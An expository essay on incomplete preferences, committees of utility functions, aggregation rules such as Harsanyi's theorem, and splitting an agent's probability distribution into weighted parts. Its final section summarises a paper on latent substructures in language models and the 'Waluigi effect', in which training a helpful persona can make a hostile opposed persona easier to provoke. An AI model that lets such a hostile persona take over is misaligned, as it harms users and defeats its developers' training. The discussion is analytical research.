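The mixture weights apples to bread 4 to 1 in rain and 1 to 4 in dry weather. It is therefore not a pair, which would have the same ratio in both states because a state's probability multiplies the weights of both foods equally. If we take the basket to be worth 1 in any weather, the mixture assigns rain a probability of 50% and ranks apples above bread in rain and below it in dry weather. Neither original member has tastes like that. The mixture is still redundant, like any mixture of existing members, so adding it to the committee changes no preference.

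Zaffalon and Miranda (2017), in *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles*, treat values mathematically as if they were probabilities, and show that state-independence then corresponds to statistical independence. In the table, each member's four numbers for apples and bread add up to 1, so we can read them as joint probabilities of a food and a kind of weather. For each original member, the food is independent of the weather. But mixing two such distributions can create a correlation, and in the mixture apples are positively correlated with rain.

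No other mixture of the two members is a pair either. The agent is indifferent between apples if it rains and an 80% chance of apples whatever the weather, because both are worth 0.8 to the apple member and 0 to the bread member. A pair that matches this indifference must either assign rain a probability of 80% or give apples no value. The same comparison with bread requires it to assign rain a probability of 20% or give bread no value. It can't assign both probabilities, so at least one food must have no value. The agent is also indifferent between a coin toss for apples or bread and a coin toss for the basket or nothing, which rules out both foods having no value and leaves only the two original members.

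This is an instance of a 1989 theorem by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. If two probability-utility pairs differ in both probability and utility but rank at least two prizes in the same order, no other pair preserves all the strict preferences they share. The pairs must differ in both, because two pairs with the same probabilities can be mixed into a third with an intermediate utility, and two with the same utilities can be mixed into a third with an intermediate probability.

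So if we require members to be pairs, the apple and bread members form the only committee for this agent, apart from rescaled copies. This is a stronger result than for the pizza committee {0, 1}, which could always gain members between its two ends. But the uniqueness depends on excluding state-dependent members, and the agent's preferences give no reason to exclude them. If anything, they favour the equal mixture of the two members. The agent strictly prefers apples to nothing and bread to nothing, but each original member is indifferent to one of these improvements. The mixture respects both strict preferences, which no pair can do.

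### When is a committee of pairs enough?

Nau studied Anscombe and Aumann's theory without completeness, for finitely many states and outcomes. If we also drop state-independence, a closed convex set of state-dependent utilities represents the agent's preferences. If we restore the usual state-independence axiom, at least one function in this set must be a probability-utility pair, but the others needn't be pairs or even mixtures of pairs.

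Nau's example has three states and three prizes. The worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. An act X gives the worst prize in state 1, the middle prize in state 2 and the best prize in state 3. The agent considers each state at least 10% likely and X at least as good as a 50% chance of the best prize. Two further preferences imply that, for any pair that gives the middle prize utility u,

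value of X − 0.5 ≥ p(1)(0.9 − u), and
value of X − 0.5 ≥ p(2)(u − 0.1).

Since u can't be both at least 0.9 and at most 0.1, at least one right-hand side is positive. Every pair must therefore assign X a value above 0.5, and the lowest possible value is about 0.564. A state-dependent utility can avoid this by assigning the middle prize at least 0.9 in state 1 and at most 0.1 in state 2. The usual axiom doesn't exclude such functions, because it carries a preference from one state to another only when each of the two lotteries being compared is the same in every state. An agent with incomplete preferences may have few preferences between such lotteries.

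Nau's stronger axiom also covers comparisons in which such lotteries are only part of a mixture. Suppose the agent prefers one act to another, and still does after we mix a different lottery into each act in one state. The agent must then also keep that preference if we mix the same two lotteries into the acts in another state, with a weight adjusted for how likely the two states might be. In the example, the first application raises the lower limit on the value of X from 0.5 to 0.54, and repeated applications bring it towards 0.564. Nau proved that, with this axiom, the representing set consists of pairs and their mixtures. The mixtures are redundant, so the pairs alone represent the preference.

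Even the usual axiom can have a large effect, though. Suppose the agent with the apple and bread members also comes to regard apples as at least as good as a 1% chance of the basket. This rules out the bread member, but mixtures that give the apple member at least 1% of the weight still fit. By state-independence, the same preference must hold in dry weather. A mixture with 1% on the apple member values apples in dry weather at 0.002 and the basket at 0.794. That ratio is below 1%, so the apple member's weight must be at least about 4%. Apples are then at least as good as a 4% chance of the basket, and applying the axiom repeatedly raises the minimum weight to 14%, then 39%, and eventually 100%. Only the apple member is left, and the agent's preferences are complete. Nau describes a collapse of this kind in an example from Seidenfeld and colleagues.

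### What different representations make unique

In the original version of that example, Seidenfeld and colleagues avoid the collapse by taking strict preference as basic. They add two strict preferences that rule out both of the original pairs but none of the mixtures between them, so no pair fits. In the apple and bread example, strictly preferring apples to nothing and the basket to apples would do the same. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use "almost" state-independent utilities, which can be arbitrarily close to constant across states whose total probability is arbitrarily close to 1. For example, if a mixture puts 99.9% of the weight on the apple member, each food's utility differs by less than 0.004 between rain and dry weather. Different convex sets of utilities can yield the same strict preferences, so the uniqueness result applies to the largest convex set of compatible utilities.

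Other theories separate tastes from beliefs more cleanly by restricting how members may differ. In *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012) distinguish indecisiveness in tastes, where all members share one probability but have different utilities, from indecisiveness in beliefs, where they share one utility but have different probabilities. The economist Truman Bewley had modelled the second case as "Knightian uncertainty". Ok and colleagues gave axioms for the first model and showed that a partial form of completeness, together with independence and continuity, characterises the two models jointly.

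If the members share a probability, the agent finds a bet on rain exactly as good as some lottery with the same prizes, and that lottery gives the probability of rain. We can then reduce every act to an ordinary lottery, so the earlier theorem fixes the utility cone. If the members share a utility instead, the preferences fix a closed convex set of probabilities. Preferences can't determine whether the members' probabilities of rain are only 20% and 80% or include everything in between, but choices from larger menus can, according to Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*.

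*Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) allows both beliefs and tastes to vary. The product form of its representation pairs every probability in one set with every utility in another. Karni and Vierø note that the closed convex set of probabilities is then unique. The utility cone is also unique, because comparisons between lotteries that don't depend on the state involve only utilities.

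The apple and bread committee doesn't have this form, because it would also need a member who expects rain and wants bread, and one who expects dry weather and wants apples. The table compares all four.

| Act | 80% rain, apples | 20% rain, bread | 80% rain, bread | 20% rain, apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket if rain, otherwise nothing | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Apples in any weather | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
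| Apples if rain, bread if dry | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bread if rain, apples if dry | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The first two members form the original committee, and the last two form another. If we measure beliefs with the first act and tastes with the second, these two committees and the committee of all four give identical results. The last two acts distinguish them. The original committee strictly prefers the act that gives apples in rain and bread in dry weather, the other committee of two strictly prefers the act that gives the reverse, and the committee of four leaves the two acts unranked. Preferences can therefore contain information about which beliefs go with which goals, but we miss it if we measure beliefs and goals separately.

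| Theory | How members may differ | What preferences determine |
|---|---|---|
| Ok and colleagues, indecisive tastes | Utilities only | One probability for each state and a utility cone |
| Bewley, indecisive beliefs | Probabilities only | One utility, up to rescaling, and a closed convex set of probabilities |
| Galaabaatar and Karni, product form | Both, in every combination | A closed convex set of probabilities and a utility cone |
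| Nau, stronger axiom | Both, in particular pairs | A closed convex set made up of pairs and their mixtures |
| Seidenfeld and colleagues | Both, and utilities may vary slightly between states | The largest convex set of compatible utilities |

Where the table lists probabilities separately from utilities, they are unique only if we assume that tastes don't vary with the state.

### What can we say about a member's beliefs?

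Without that assumption, an observer can't tell whether members disagree about the weather or only about when food is more valuable. Both members could think rain is 50% likely. The apple member could value apples at 1.6 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather, while the bread member values bread at 0.4 in rain and 1.6 in dry weather. The products of probability and value are the same as before, so the committee's preferences are too.

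Changing the probabilities cannot remove the disagreement about food, however, because in each kind of weather one member prefers apples to bread and the other prefers bread to apples. A member's v determines its tastes within each state, up to positive affine rescaling. If v is constant across the outcomes in some state, the member either gives that state probability zero or doesn't care what happens in it, and we can't tell which from v.

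To say more about beliefs, we need prizes whose value we can assume is the same in every state. If the basket is such a prize, we can find the range of the members' probabilities of rain in the same way as the range of t for the pizzas. We compare a bet that gives the agent a basket if it rains with lotteries that give a basket with a known probability. The agent leaves the bet unranked against lotteries whose probability is between 20% and 80%, which are the members' lowest and highest probabilities of rain.

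Karni and Vierø proved that, in the product form, this range does not depend on the sizes of the two payoffs or the members' attitudes to risk. Their payoffs are sums of money, and every member prefers more money to less. The apple and bread committee shows why that matters. If the prize is apples, the bread member is indifferent to the bet, and the agent's preferences fit a probability of exactly 80%. If the prize is bread, they fit exactly 20%. An observer who used only one of these prizes would conclude that the agent had a definite belief about the weather and miss the disagreement between its members.

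## Decision rules that go beyond unanimity

Unanimity gives Wentworth's agent no ranking of pepperoni and mushroom. If the restaurant can't put both toppings on one pizza, the agent still has to order something. It could let its committee vote, or add up the members' utilities. Economists and philosophers developed such rules for groups of people whose members are known, but an incomplete preference doesn't determine which utility functions make up the committee. Two committees that represent the same preference can therefore order different pizzas under the same rule.

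### Four rules and four harmless changes

Suppose the agent can choose any lottery that gives a pepperoni pizza with probability q and a mushroom pizza otherwise. Member 1 values this lottery at q and member 0 values it at 1 − q, so the committee {0, 1} ranks no two of these lotteries. The sum rule maximises the members' total utility, and maximin maximises the utility of the worst-off member. The Nash product rule, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, maximises the product of the members' gains over a fallback, here a plain pizza. Under majority rule, one lottery beats another if more members prefer it.

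The table gives the q that each rule selects for {0, 1} and for four rewritten versions of it, all of which represent the same preference. "Tie" means that every q is equally good.

| Rule | {0, 1} | Add 0.5 to member 1's utilities | Double member 1's utilities | List member 1 twice | Add member 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Tie | Tie | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximin | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
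| Nash product | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.61 |
| Majority | Tie | Tie | Tie | 1 | 1 |

Adding constants to the members' utilities doesn't change what the sum rule chooses, but rescaling one member's utilities can. Doubling member 1's utilities makes the rule choose pepperoni for certain. Under maximin, the same doubling works against member 1, because larger numbers make member 1 look better off. The rule now equalises 2q and 1 − q, which gives q = 1/3.

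Adding a copy of a member doesn't change the maximin ranking, because the copy never gives a lower value than the original. Adding a weighted average of members doesn't change it either, because the average is never below the lowest value being averaged. But adding a mixture whose weights don't add up to 1 can change the ranking. For example, if we divide all of member 0.5's utilities by ten and add the result to the set, this new member values every lottery at 0.05. That is the lowest value any member gives for every q between 0.05 and 0.95, so all of these lotteries tie.

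The Nash product uses gains, so constants added to a member's utility cancel, and rescaling that utility multiplies every product by the same number, which doesn't change which option is best. Duplicating a member can change it. With member 1 listed twice, the product is q²(1 − q), which is largest at q = 2/3. Majority rule uses only the order of each member's utilities, so rescaling doesn't affect it either, but adding members can. Members 0 and 1 are tied at one vote each, so adding member 0.75 gives pepperoni a majority, and adding member 0.25 instead gives mushroom a majority. The choice of committee can therefore determine what the agent eats.

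Shifting and rescaling also cause problems when combining different people's utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that adding utilities makes sense only if people's units are comparable, and that maximin requires comparable levels. It also reports a theorem by Amartya Sen about rules whose rankings stay the same when each person's utilities are separately shifted and rescaled. With three or more options, no such rule can produce a complete and transitive ranking for every possible combination of people's utilities, respect unanimous strict preferences, rank each pair by the utilities for that pair alone, and avoid making one person a dictator.

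The Nash product violates the condition about pairs because it also compares every option with the fallback. If the fallback is a coin toss between mushroom and plain, member 0 has utility 0.5 from it, and the rule selects q = 1/4 instead of 1/2. Majority rule can violate transitivity. For example, if three members have utilities (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, then two prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok, two prefer Bangkok to Cardiff, and two prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam.

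When two people have the same tastes, the fact that both need to be fed is a fair reason to give those tastes more weight, but listing the same utility function twice only lengthens the list and gives no such reason.

### Rules that depend only on the cone

Let F(U) be the choice or ranking that a rule produces from a committee U. If the agent's preference alone determines the result, F(U) must equal F(V) whenever U and V represent the same preference. By the uniqueness theorem, U and V represent the same preference exactly when ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩, so F(U) must depend only on the utility cone ⟨U⟩. None of the four rules in the table meets this condition.

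*Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2015) studies an agent with incomplete preferences over money lotteries who follows the maxim "when in doubt, go with certainty". The agent values each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent, which is the smallest sum that has the same expected utility as the lottery under some utility function in the set. If the certainty equivalents for an even chance of $0 or $10,000 range from $3,500 to $4,500, the agent values the lottery at $3,500.

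The agent considers the lottery at least as good as $3,500 but not at least as good as any larger sum, so this number doesn't depend on how we write the committee. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved that every preference of the kind they study has exactly one cautious completion. But the preference doesn't require the agent to be cautious. A bold agent could value the lottery at $4,500, the smallest sum that is at least as good as the lottery, and this number also depends only on the preference. Given a choice between $4,000 and the lottery, the cautious agent takes the money and the bold one takes the lottery.

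The cautious agent also violates independence. In one of the paper's examples, with two members, the agent prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, which it values at about $2,904. Dividing both chances of winning by four reverses this preference, because the agent values the 25% chance of $3,000 at $530 and the 20% chance of $4,000 at $535. More than half of the 95 people in an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the same pair of choices.

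Danan (2022) proved in *Partial Utilitarianism* that some such sacrifice is unavoidable. The theorem concerns rules that turn each set of utility functions into a single ranking of lotteries. If the ranking must be complete, satisfy independence, treat two lotteries as equal when each function assigns them equal utility, and compare two lotteries only by their own utilities, then the rule must rank all lotteries equally.

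The pizza example shows how the proof works. With {0, 1} and all the averages between them, the gain from replacing mushroom with pepperoni ranges from −1 to 1, and so does the gain from the reverse. The rule has no basis for treating the two pizzas differently, so completeness requires it to rank them equally. Independence implies that narrowing the range of gains can't overturn a ranking. For {0.6, 0.9} the gain from choosing pepperoni ranges only from 0.2 to 0.8, so the rule must rank the pizzas equally here too, even though both members rank pepperoni higher.

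Danan therefore proposes two stages. The agent first uses unanimity, which is coherent but incomplete, and falls back on a complete rule when unanimity does not rank the options. One family of fallback rules values an option at α times its lowest value plus (1 − α) times its highest. α sets the degree of caution, and the incomplete preference does not determine it.

### Fixing each member's range

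A common repair puts all the members on one scale, as the pizza example does by giving plain 0 and both toppings 1. This undoes any shift or rescaling. It also makes maximin depend only on the cone, because the agent's comparisons of an option with lotteries between both toppings and plain determine the lowest utility that any member gives that option.

The repair requires us to choose which two points to fix, and that choice can change the result. For {1/3, 2/3} on the usual scale, maximin selects the coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom. Suppose we use a pepperoni scale instead, where the step from plain to pepperoni is worth 1 to every member. Member 1/3 then values mushroom at 2 and member 2/3 values it at 1/2, so maximin selects pepperoni for certain. On the corresponding mushroom scale, it selects mushroom for certain. The sum rule does the opposite, selecting mushroom on the pepperoni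 scale and pepperoni on the mushroom scale.

Plain and both toppings may not be the right fixed points, even though every member ranks them worst and best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection to using people's worst and best options this way. Doing so treats someone content with cheap food as no better off, on that diet, than someone satisfied only by caviar is when eating it, which isn't obviously fair. With a committee, it isn't even clear what would make two members' best levels equal, since the agent's preferences don't compare them.

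Another approach scales each member by the largest gain it could get from the available options. Kalai proposed a bargaining rule of this kind after noticing that, under Nash's rule, a player can often gain by pretending to be two. According to *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986), Kalai's rule removes this advantage under his own definition of pretending to be two, but not if the player can divide the payoff between the two agents in any way. Dividing a committee member like that isn't harmless anyway, since replacing member 0.5 with members 0 and 1, for example, widens the cone.

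One version of Kalai's rule divides each member's gain over plain by that member's largest possible gain, and maximises the smallest of these shares. It passes all four tests. A mixture's largest possible gain can't exceed the same mixture of its members' largest possible gains, so the mixture's share is never below the smallest of its members' shares. For {0, 1} the rule selects q = 1/2.

But the result depends on the menu. Suppose pepperoni is scarce and q can be at most 0.6. Member 1's largest possible gain falls to 0.6, so the rule equalises q/0.6 and 1 − q, which gives q = 3/8. The agent no longer chooses q = 1/2, even though it is still available and the agent's preferences haven't changed.

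*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that we should equalise the variance of the utilities because this best gives everyone an "equal say". To do this, we must know who counts as a member. In the committee {0, 0.7, 0.75}, member 0.7 is redundant. If we equalise the variance of all three members' utilities over the four pizzas and add the utilities up, pepperoni wins, but if we first remove member 0.7, mushroom wins.

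### Using only the extreme members

We can remove copies and mixtures by using only the extreme members, when these form a unique smallest committee. Rules that are unaffected by shifts and rescalings, such as majority rule and the Nash product, then depend only on the cone. In the pizza example, majority rule doesn't help when the agent leaves the toppings unranked, because the two extreme members always disagree. Adding the utilities gives an answer if we also fix their scale. On the usual scale, the agent chooses pepperoni when the smallest and largest t add up to more than 1.

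This repair adds the assumption that each corner of the cone should get one vote. Suppose the committee {0, 1} gains a third member that values pepperoni at 0.99, mushroom at 0, plain at 0 and both toppings at 1. This member is nearly a copy of member 1, and no change that the other two accept can lower its utility by more than 0.01. But it isn't redundant, because it makes the agent strictly prefer a coin toss between both toppings and plain to a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom, whereas an agent with committee {0, 1} is indifferent. All three members are extreme, so each gets a vote. Majority rule now chooses pepperoni, and the Nash product moves from q = 1/2 to q = 2/3. A tiny difference in preferences therefore has almost the same effect as listing member 1 twice.

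More than one smallest committee can represent the traveller who ranks no two different lotteries over the three cities. One consists of the three members whose majority preferences run in a circle. Another has the members (2, 0, 1), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and in it Amsterdam beats each of the other cities by two votes to one. Swapping the cities' names in this second committee gives smallest committees that choose Bangkok or Cardiff by majority.

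### Weights from outside

If we know how much each member counts, we can maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. A weight of 0.6 on member 1 and 0.4 on member 0 gives the same ranking as member 0.6 alone, so the agent chooses pepperoni. The weights are meaningful only if each member's utility scale is fixed, since doubling member 1's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight. For any committee, choosing the weights picks one function from the cone. That function ranks every pair, so the weights add exactly the rankings that the agent's preference lacks.

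The Nash product does not avoid this, because it sets weights implicitly even though it takes none as input. At the lottery it selects, each member in effect has a weight of 1 divided by its gain. With member 1 listed twice, the gains at q = 2/3 are 2/3 for each copy and 1/3 for member 0. The copies therefore have weights of 1.5 each, which together balance member 0's weight of 3. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classifies this as a collective normalisation, in which the scale for one utility function may depend on all the others. Duplication matters here because each copy adds its own weight.

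Weights between people also can't complete one person's incomplete preferences. In *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2010) gave each person a set of possible utility functions and studied rules that derive society's range of utilities for an option from each person's range for it. They found that under any such rule that respects unanimous preferences, society can have a single utility function only if everyone whose preferences count has one.

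Their rules also allow the weights to be only partly specified. A single list of weights gives a weighted sum, and allowing every possible list gives unanimity. For a case in between, suppose we know only that member 1's weight, on the usual scale, is between 0.4 and 0.7 and that member 0 has the rest. The committee {0, 1} then becomes {0.4, 0.7}. The new committee still can't rank pepperoni and mushroom, but it prefers pepperoni to a 30% chance of both toppings and a 70% chance of plain, whereas {0, 1} couldn't rank those two options.

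## Splitting a decisive agent into weighted parts

Weights turn a committee into a single utility function that ranks every pair of options. We can also work backwards from an agent that already ranks every pair to the parts and weights that could have produced its utility function. Under the unanimity rule, all the members of such an agent's committee are rescalings of one function, apart from constants. But if the parts settle their disagreements by adding up weighted utilities, they can have very different preferences, and the agent's preferences don't determine the parts or their weights.

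### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the basic result about weighted sums in 1955, for a society made up of individuals. Suppose each individual has complete preferences over lotteries, with utility functions u₁ to uₙ, and society has complete preferences of its own, with utility function u₀. The Pareto condition requires society to consider p at least as good as q whenever every individual does. As Danan and colleagues state the theorem, this condition holds exactly when

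u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where none of the weights θ is negative and γ is a constant. If society only has to be indifferent whenever every individual is, the weights can be negative. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, and later authors published a variety of other proofs.

Under the Pareto condition, society accepts every change that all the individuals accept. Society's utility function, u₀, would therefore be redundant in a committee of the individuals, so the test for redundant members gives the weights.

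If we treat an agent as the society and its parts as the individuals, we can use the theorem to refute a proposed list of parts. Suppose an agent has the utilities of member 1/2, and someone suggests that its parts are members 0 and 0.4. Both parts prefer a mushroom pizza to a gamble with a 90% chance of pepperoni and a 10% chance of both toppings. Member 0 values the gamble at 0.1 and mushroom at 1, and member 0.4 values them at 0.46 and 0.6. But the agent prefers the gamble, which it values at 0.55, to mushroom, which it values at 0.5, so no non-negative weights on these two parts can produce its preferences.

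### One utility function, many lists of parts

Many other lists fit this agent. Member 1/2 can be its only part, in which case the agent has no internal conflict. Member 1/2 is also the average of members 0 and 1, so the agent can instead have one part that cares only about pepperoni and another that cares only about mushrooms. More generally, two equally weighted parts can be 1/2 − d and 1/2 + d for any d from 0 to 1/2, such as 1/4 and 3/4. If the weights can differ, the parts can be any two members on opposite sides of 1/2, such as 0 and 0.6 with weights 1/6 and 5/6.

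For any function v, the agent's utility function u is the average of v and 2u − v, so the parts don't have to favor toppings. In the split shown in the table, v is higher for a plain pizza than for any other.

| Pizza | Part that wants plain | Balancing part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both toppings | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The agent never goes against a preference that both parts share, so the Pareto condition holds.

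Even when we know the parts, the weights may not be unique. Suppose the parts are members 0, 1/2 and 1. We can give member 1/2 any weight w from 0 to 1 and divide the rest equally between the other two. For example, the weights could be (1/2, 0, 1/2), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) or (0, 1, 0).

*Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* lists two further conditions, strong Pareto and independent prospects. Strong Pareto requires society to strictly prefer p to q if at least one individual does and the rest consider p at least as good. This makes every weight positive, but member 1/2 can still have any weight strictly between 0 and 1. Independent prospects requires that, for each individual, there be two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that individual is not. The weights are then unique up to a common multiplier. Members 0 and 1 meet this condition, because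 only member 0 cares about the difference between mushroom and plain, and only member 1 cares about the difference between pepperoni and plain. With member 1/2 added, the condition fails, because whenever two of the three members are indifferent between two lotteries, the third is too.

The independent prospects condition is sufficient for unique weights but not necessary. For example, an agent with the utilities of member 0 must give all the weight to member 0, even if members 1/2 and 1 are on the list, because giving weight to either would raise the value of pepperoni above zero. Amarante (2017) derived a necessary and sufficient condition in *Uniqueness of the weights in Harsanyi-type theorems*.

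The weights also depend on the scale of each part's utilities, so Danan calls them "almost arbitrary" unless the utilities are fixed. He contrasts Harsanyi's theorem with Philippe Mongin's 1994 theorem about rules that assign a social ranking to every possible list of individual utilities. If such a rule ranks each pair of options using only the utilities for that pair, and meets Harsanyi's other requirements, its weights are the same for every list and unique up to a common multiplier. But such a rule describes what society would prefer if the individuals had different utilities, and a single agent's preferences contain no such information.

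Other theorems go further and make the weights equal. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) argues that a theory is incomplete if it leaves users to choose weights case by case, and gives axioms under which every individual counts equally. These axioms apply to individuals who are already known. They would not help an observer identify the parts of the pizza agent, because equally weighted members 0 and 1 produce the same agent as equally weighted members 1/4 and 3/4.

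### Parts with incomplete preferences

A decisive agent can also have indecisive parts. Danan and colleagues extended Harsanyi's theorem to individuals with incomplete preferences, each represented by a convex set of utility functions. If society's preferences are complete and the individuals have finite committees, society's utility function is a weighted sum of functions, one from each individual's set, plus a constant. They point out that non-uniqueness is more severe here because society chooses a function for each individual as well as the weights.

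Suppose the agent with t = 1/2 has two parts. The mushroom part has the committee {0, 0.4}, and the pepperoni part has the committee {0.6, 1}. Each part can contribute any function between its two members. The table shows four ways to produce the agent.

| Mushroom part's function | Pepperoni part's function | Pepperoni part's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 5/6 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
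| 0.4 | 1 | 1/6 |

If the parts had complete preferences, such as those of members 0.4 and 0.6, their weights would have to be equal. Because their preferences are incomplete, the pepperoni part could have anywhere from a sixth to five sixths of the weight, even though we know each part's preferences exactly and have fixed the scale of every utility function.

The ambiguity is greater still if the only requirement is that society be indifferent whenever every individual is. Society may use two functions from the same individual, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. In an example by Danan and colleagues with four outcomes, one individual has the utilities (1, 1, 0, 0), and the other has a set of utility functions containing every mixture of (1, 0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 1, 0). Society's utilities are (4, 1, 1, 0), which is the first individual's function plus twice (1, 0,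 1, 0) minus (−1, 0, 1, 0). No single function from the second individual's set can replace the two used here, whatever its weight.

The agent's preferences also leave the number of parts undetermined. In their 2014 working paper, Danan and colleagues note that when the individuals have finite committees, we can treat each extreme member as an artificial individual with complete preferences and apply Harsanyi's original theorem. The pizza agent would then have the same preferences but four decisive parts, with t equal to 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, instead of two indecisive ones.

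### Agents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) apply a similar idea to neural networks. They describe an agent by the probability it gives to each possible outcome, such as each word a language model could produce next. They define the agent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of that probability, because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of the training text. The probabilities therefore represent both what the agent expects and what it favours.

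The parts of an agent are also distributions, and logarithmic pooling combines them. For each outcome, we raise each part's probability to the power of that part's weight and multiply the results. This gives a weighted geometric mean. We then divide by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where the weights β add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns this into Harsanyi's formula, with log-probabilities as the utilities and −log Z as the constant.

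A distribution contains more information than a ranking of lotteries. Doubling an agent's utilities leaves its preferences over lotteries unchanged, but doubling its log-probabilities squares the probabilities, which gives a different distribution after renormalizing. So the scale of each part's utilities is no longer arbitrary, but the parts are still not unique.

### Splitting a distribution

Suppose an agent orders pepperoni with probability 0.5, mushroom with probability 0.3 and plain with probability 0.2. We can choose one of two equally weighted parts freely and then calculate the other. Let the first part have probabilities 1/3, 0.4 and 4/15. For each pizza, we square the agent's probability and divide by the first part's probability, which gives 0.75, 0.225 and 0.15. Dividing these by their sum, 1.125, gives the second part's probabilities, which are 0.667, 0.2 and 0.133. The table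 shows a check of this result.

| Pizza | Calculated part | Chosen part | Geometric mean | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.471 | 0.5 |
| Mushroom | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.283 | 0.3 |
| Plain | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.189 | 0.2 |

The geometric means add up to 0.943, and dividing each by this total gives the agent's probabilities. The agent orders pepperoni most often, but the chosen part favours mushroom.

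Lee and colleagues prove in their Theorem 11 that we can split any distribution without zeros into any number of parts, two or more, that all differ from one another and from the original. We can fix the weights in advance, as long as at least two are positive. The proof uses the method above, choosing all the parts but one and then defining the last so that together they pool to the original distribution.

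This leaves almost no limit on what a part can be. A part that orders plain 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time fits the same agent if the other part has the probabilities 0.725, 0.261 and 0.014. The first part could also have 99% of the weight, but the other part would then have to be about 10¹²⁹ times as likely to order pepperoni as plain, which is mathematically possible but absurdly unrealistic for a diner. Averaging the probabilities directly, which statisticians call linear pooling, is more restrictive. A part that has half the weight and orders plain 80% of the time would make the whole agent order plain at least 40% of the time.

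Theorem 12 covers the case where we specify some parts beforehand, which can be any distributions without zeros. We can always recover the original agent by adding at least two more parts, provided the first of these has positive weight. The agent's distribution therefore never rules out an observer's belief that the agent contains a particular part.

Zero probabilities are the exception. If any part with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the whole agent does too, so an agent that sometimes orders plain can't have a part that never does. This rarely helps with language models, because their last step, the softmax function, gives every possible next word a positive probability.

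### Requiring every part to benefit

Lee and colleagues also study a stricter kind of split, in which every part must benefit from belonging to the whole. A part's benefit is the change in its expected log-probability when outcomes follow the whole's distribution instead of the part's own. The split in the last table fails this test. The part that favours mushroom loses about 0.003, and the part that favours pepperoni loses about 0.23 because the whole orders pepperoni less often than that part would.

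No split meets the requirement when there are only two outcomes. With two parts, the whole's probability for an outcome lies between theirs, and a part gains only if the whole gives that part's preferred outcome a higher probability than the part itself does. Both parts therefore lose if they prefer different outcomes, and the part with the stronger preference loses if they prefer the same one. A whole that gives every outcome the same probability has no beneficial split either, because each part would expect to do better under its own distribution.

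The requirement also rules out parts that are all nearly identical to the whole. The weighted gains and losses of such parts add up to zero to a first approximation, so some part must lose unless these first-order effects are all zero.

With three or more outcomes, all the parts can benefit if they share a favourite but have different second choices. The table shows two such splits of the same agent into equally weighted parts.

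| Distribution | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Plain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | |
| Split A, one part | 0.899 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| Split A, other part | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Split B, one part | 0.8293 | 0.1702 | 0.0005 | 0.18 |
| Split B, other part | 0.8293 | 0.0005 | 0.1702 | 0.18 |

Each part nearly vetoes the other's second choice, so the whole agent orders pepperoni more often than either part would alone. But both splits satisfy the requirement, so it doesn't make the parts unique.

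This holds whenever a beneficial split exists. If we change one part slightly and adjust another to keep the whole unchanged, every gain changes only slightly, so all of them stay positive. The requirement doesn't fix the number of parts either. We can replace the first part of split A with two near-copies, (0.890, 0.109, 0.001) and (0.907, 0.092, 0.001), that share its weight. All three parts benefit, with gains of about 0.14, 0.12 and 0.13. The result about near-duplicates doesn't rule this out, because it concerns near-copies of the whole, not of a part.

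Whether a part benefits can also depend on how finely we divide it. Lee and colleagues prove that we can split a part that gains so that one of its subparts loses, although the whole stays the same. A sufficiently uneven split always has this effect.

### Personas in language models

The paper uses this framework to analyse the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to provoke hostile behaviour. "Luigi" is the helpful persona and "Waluigi" its opposite. Two parts count as opposed if their log-probabilities are negatively correlated under the whole's distribution. The theorem is that if Luigi's weight rises while the whole barely changes, and no part that agrees with Luigi loses weight, then some part opposed to Luigi must gain weight.

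Lee and colleagues state that they do not claim to identify mechanisms in any particular model with this analysis. Their results don't require the parts to be interpretable or to correspond to a circuit or persona inside a trained network. Lee and colleagues describe "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as heuristic names for components of the probability model.

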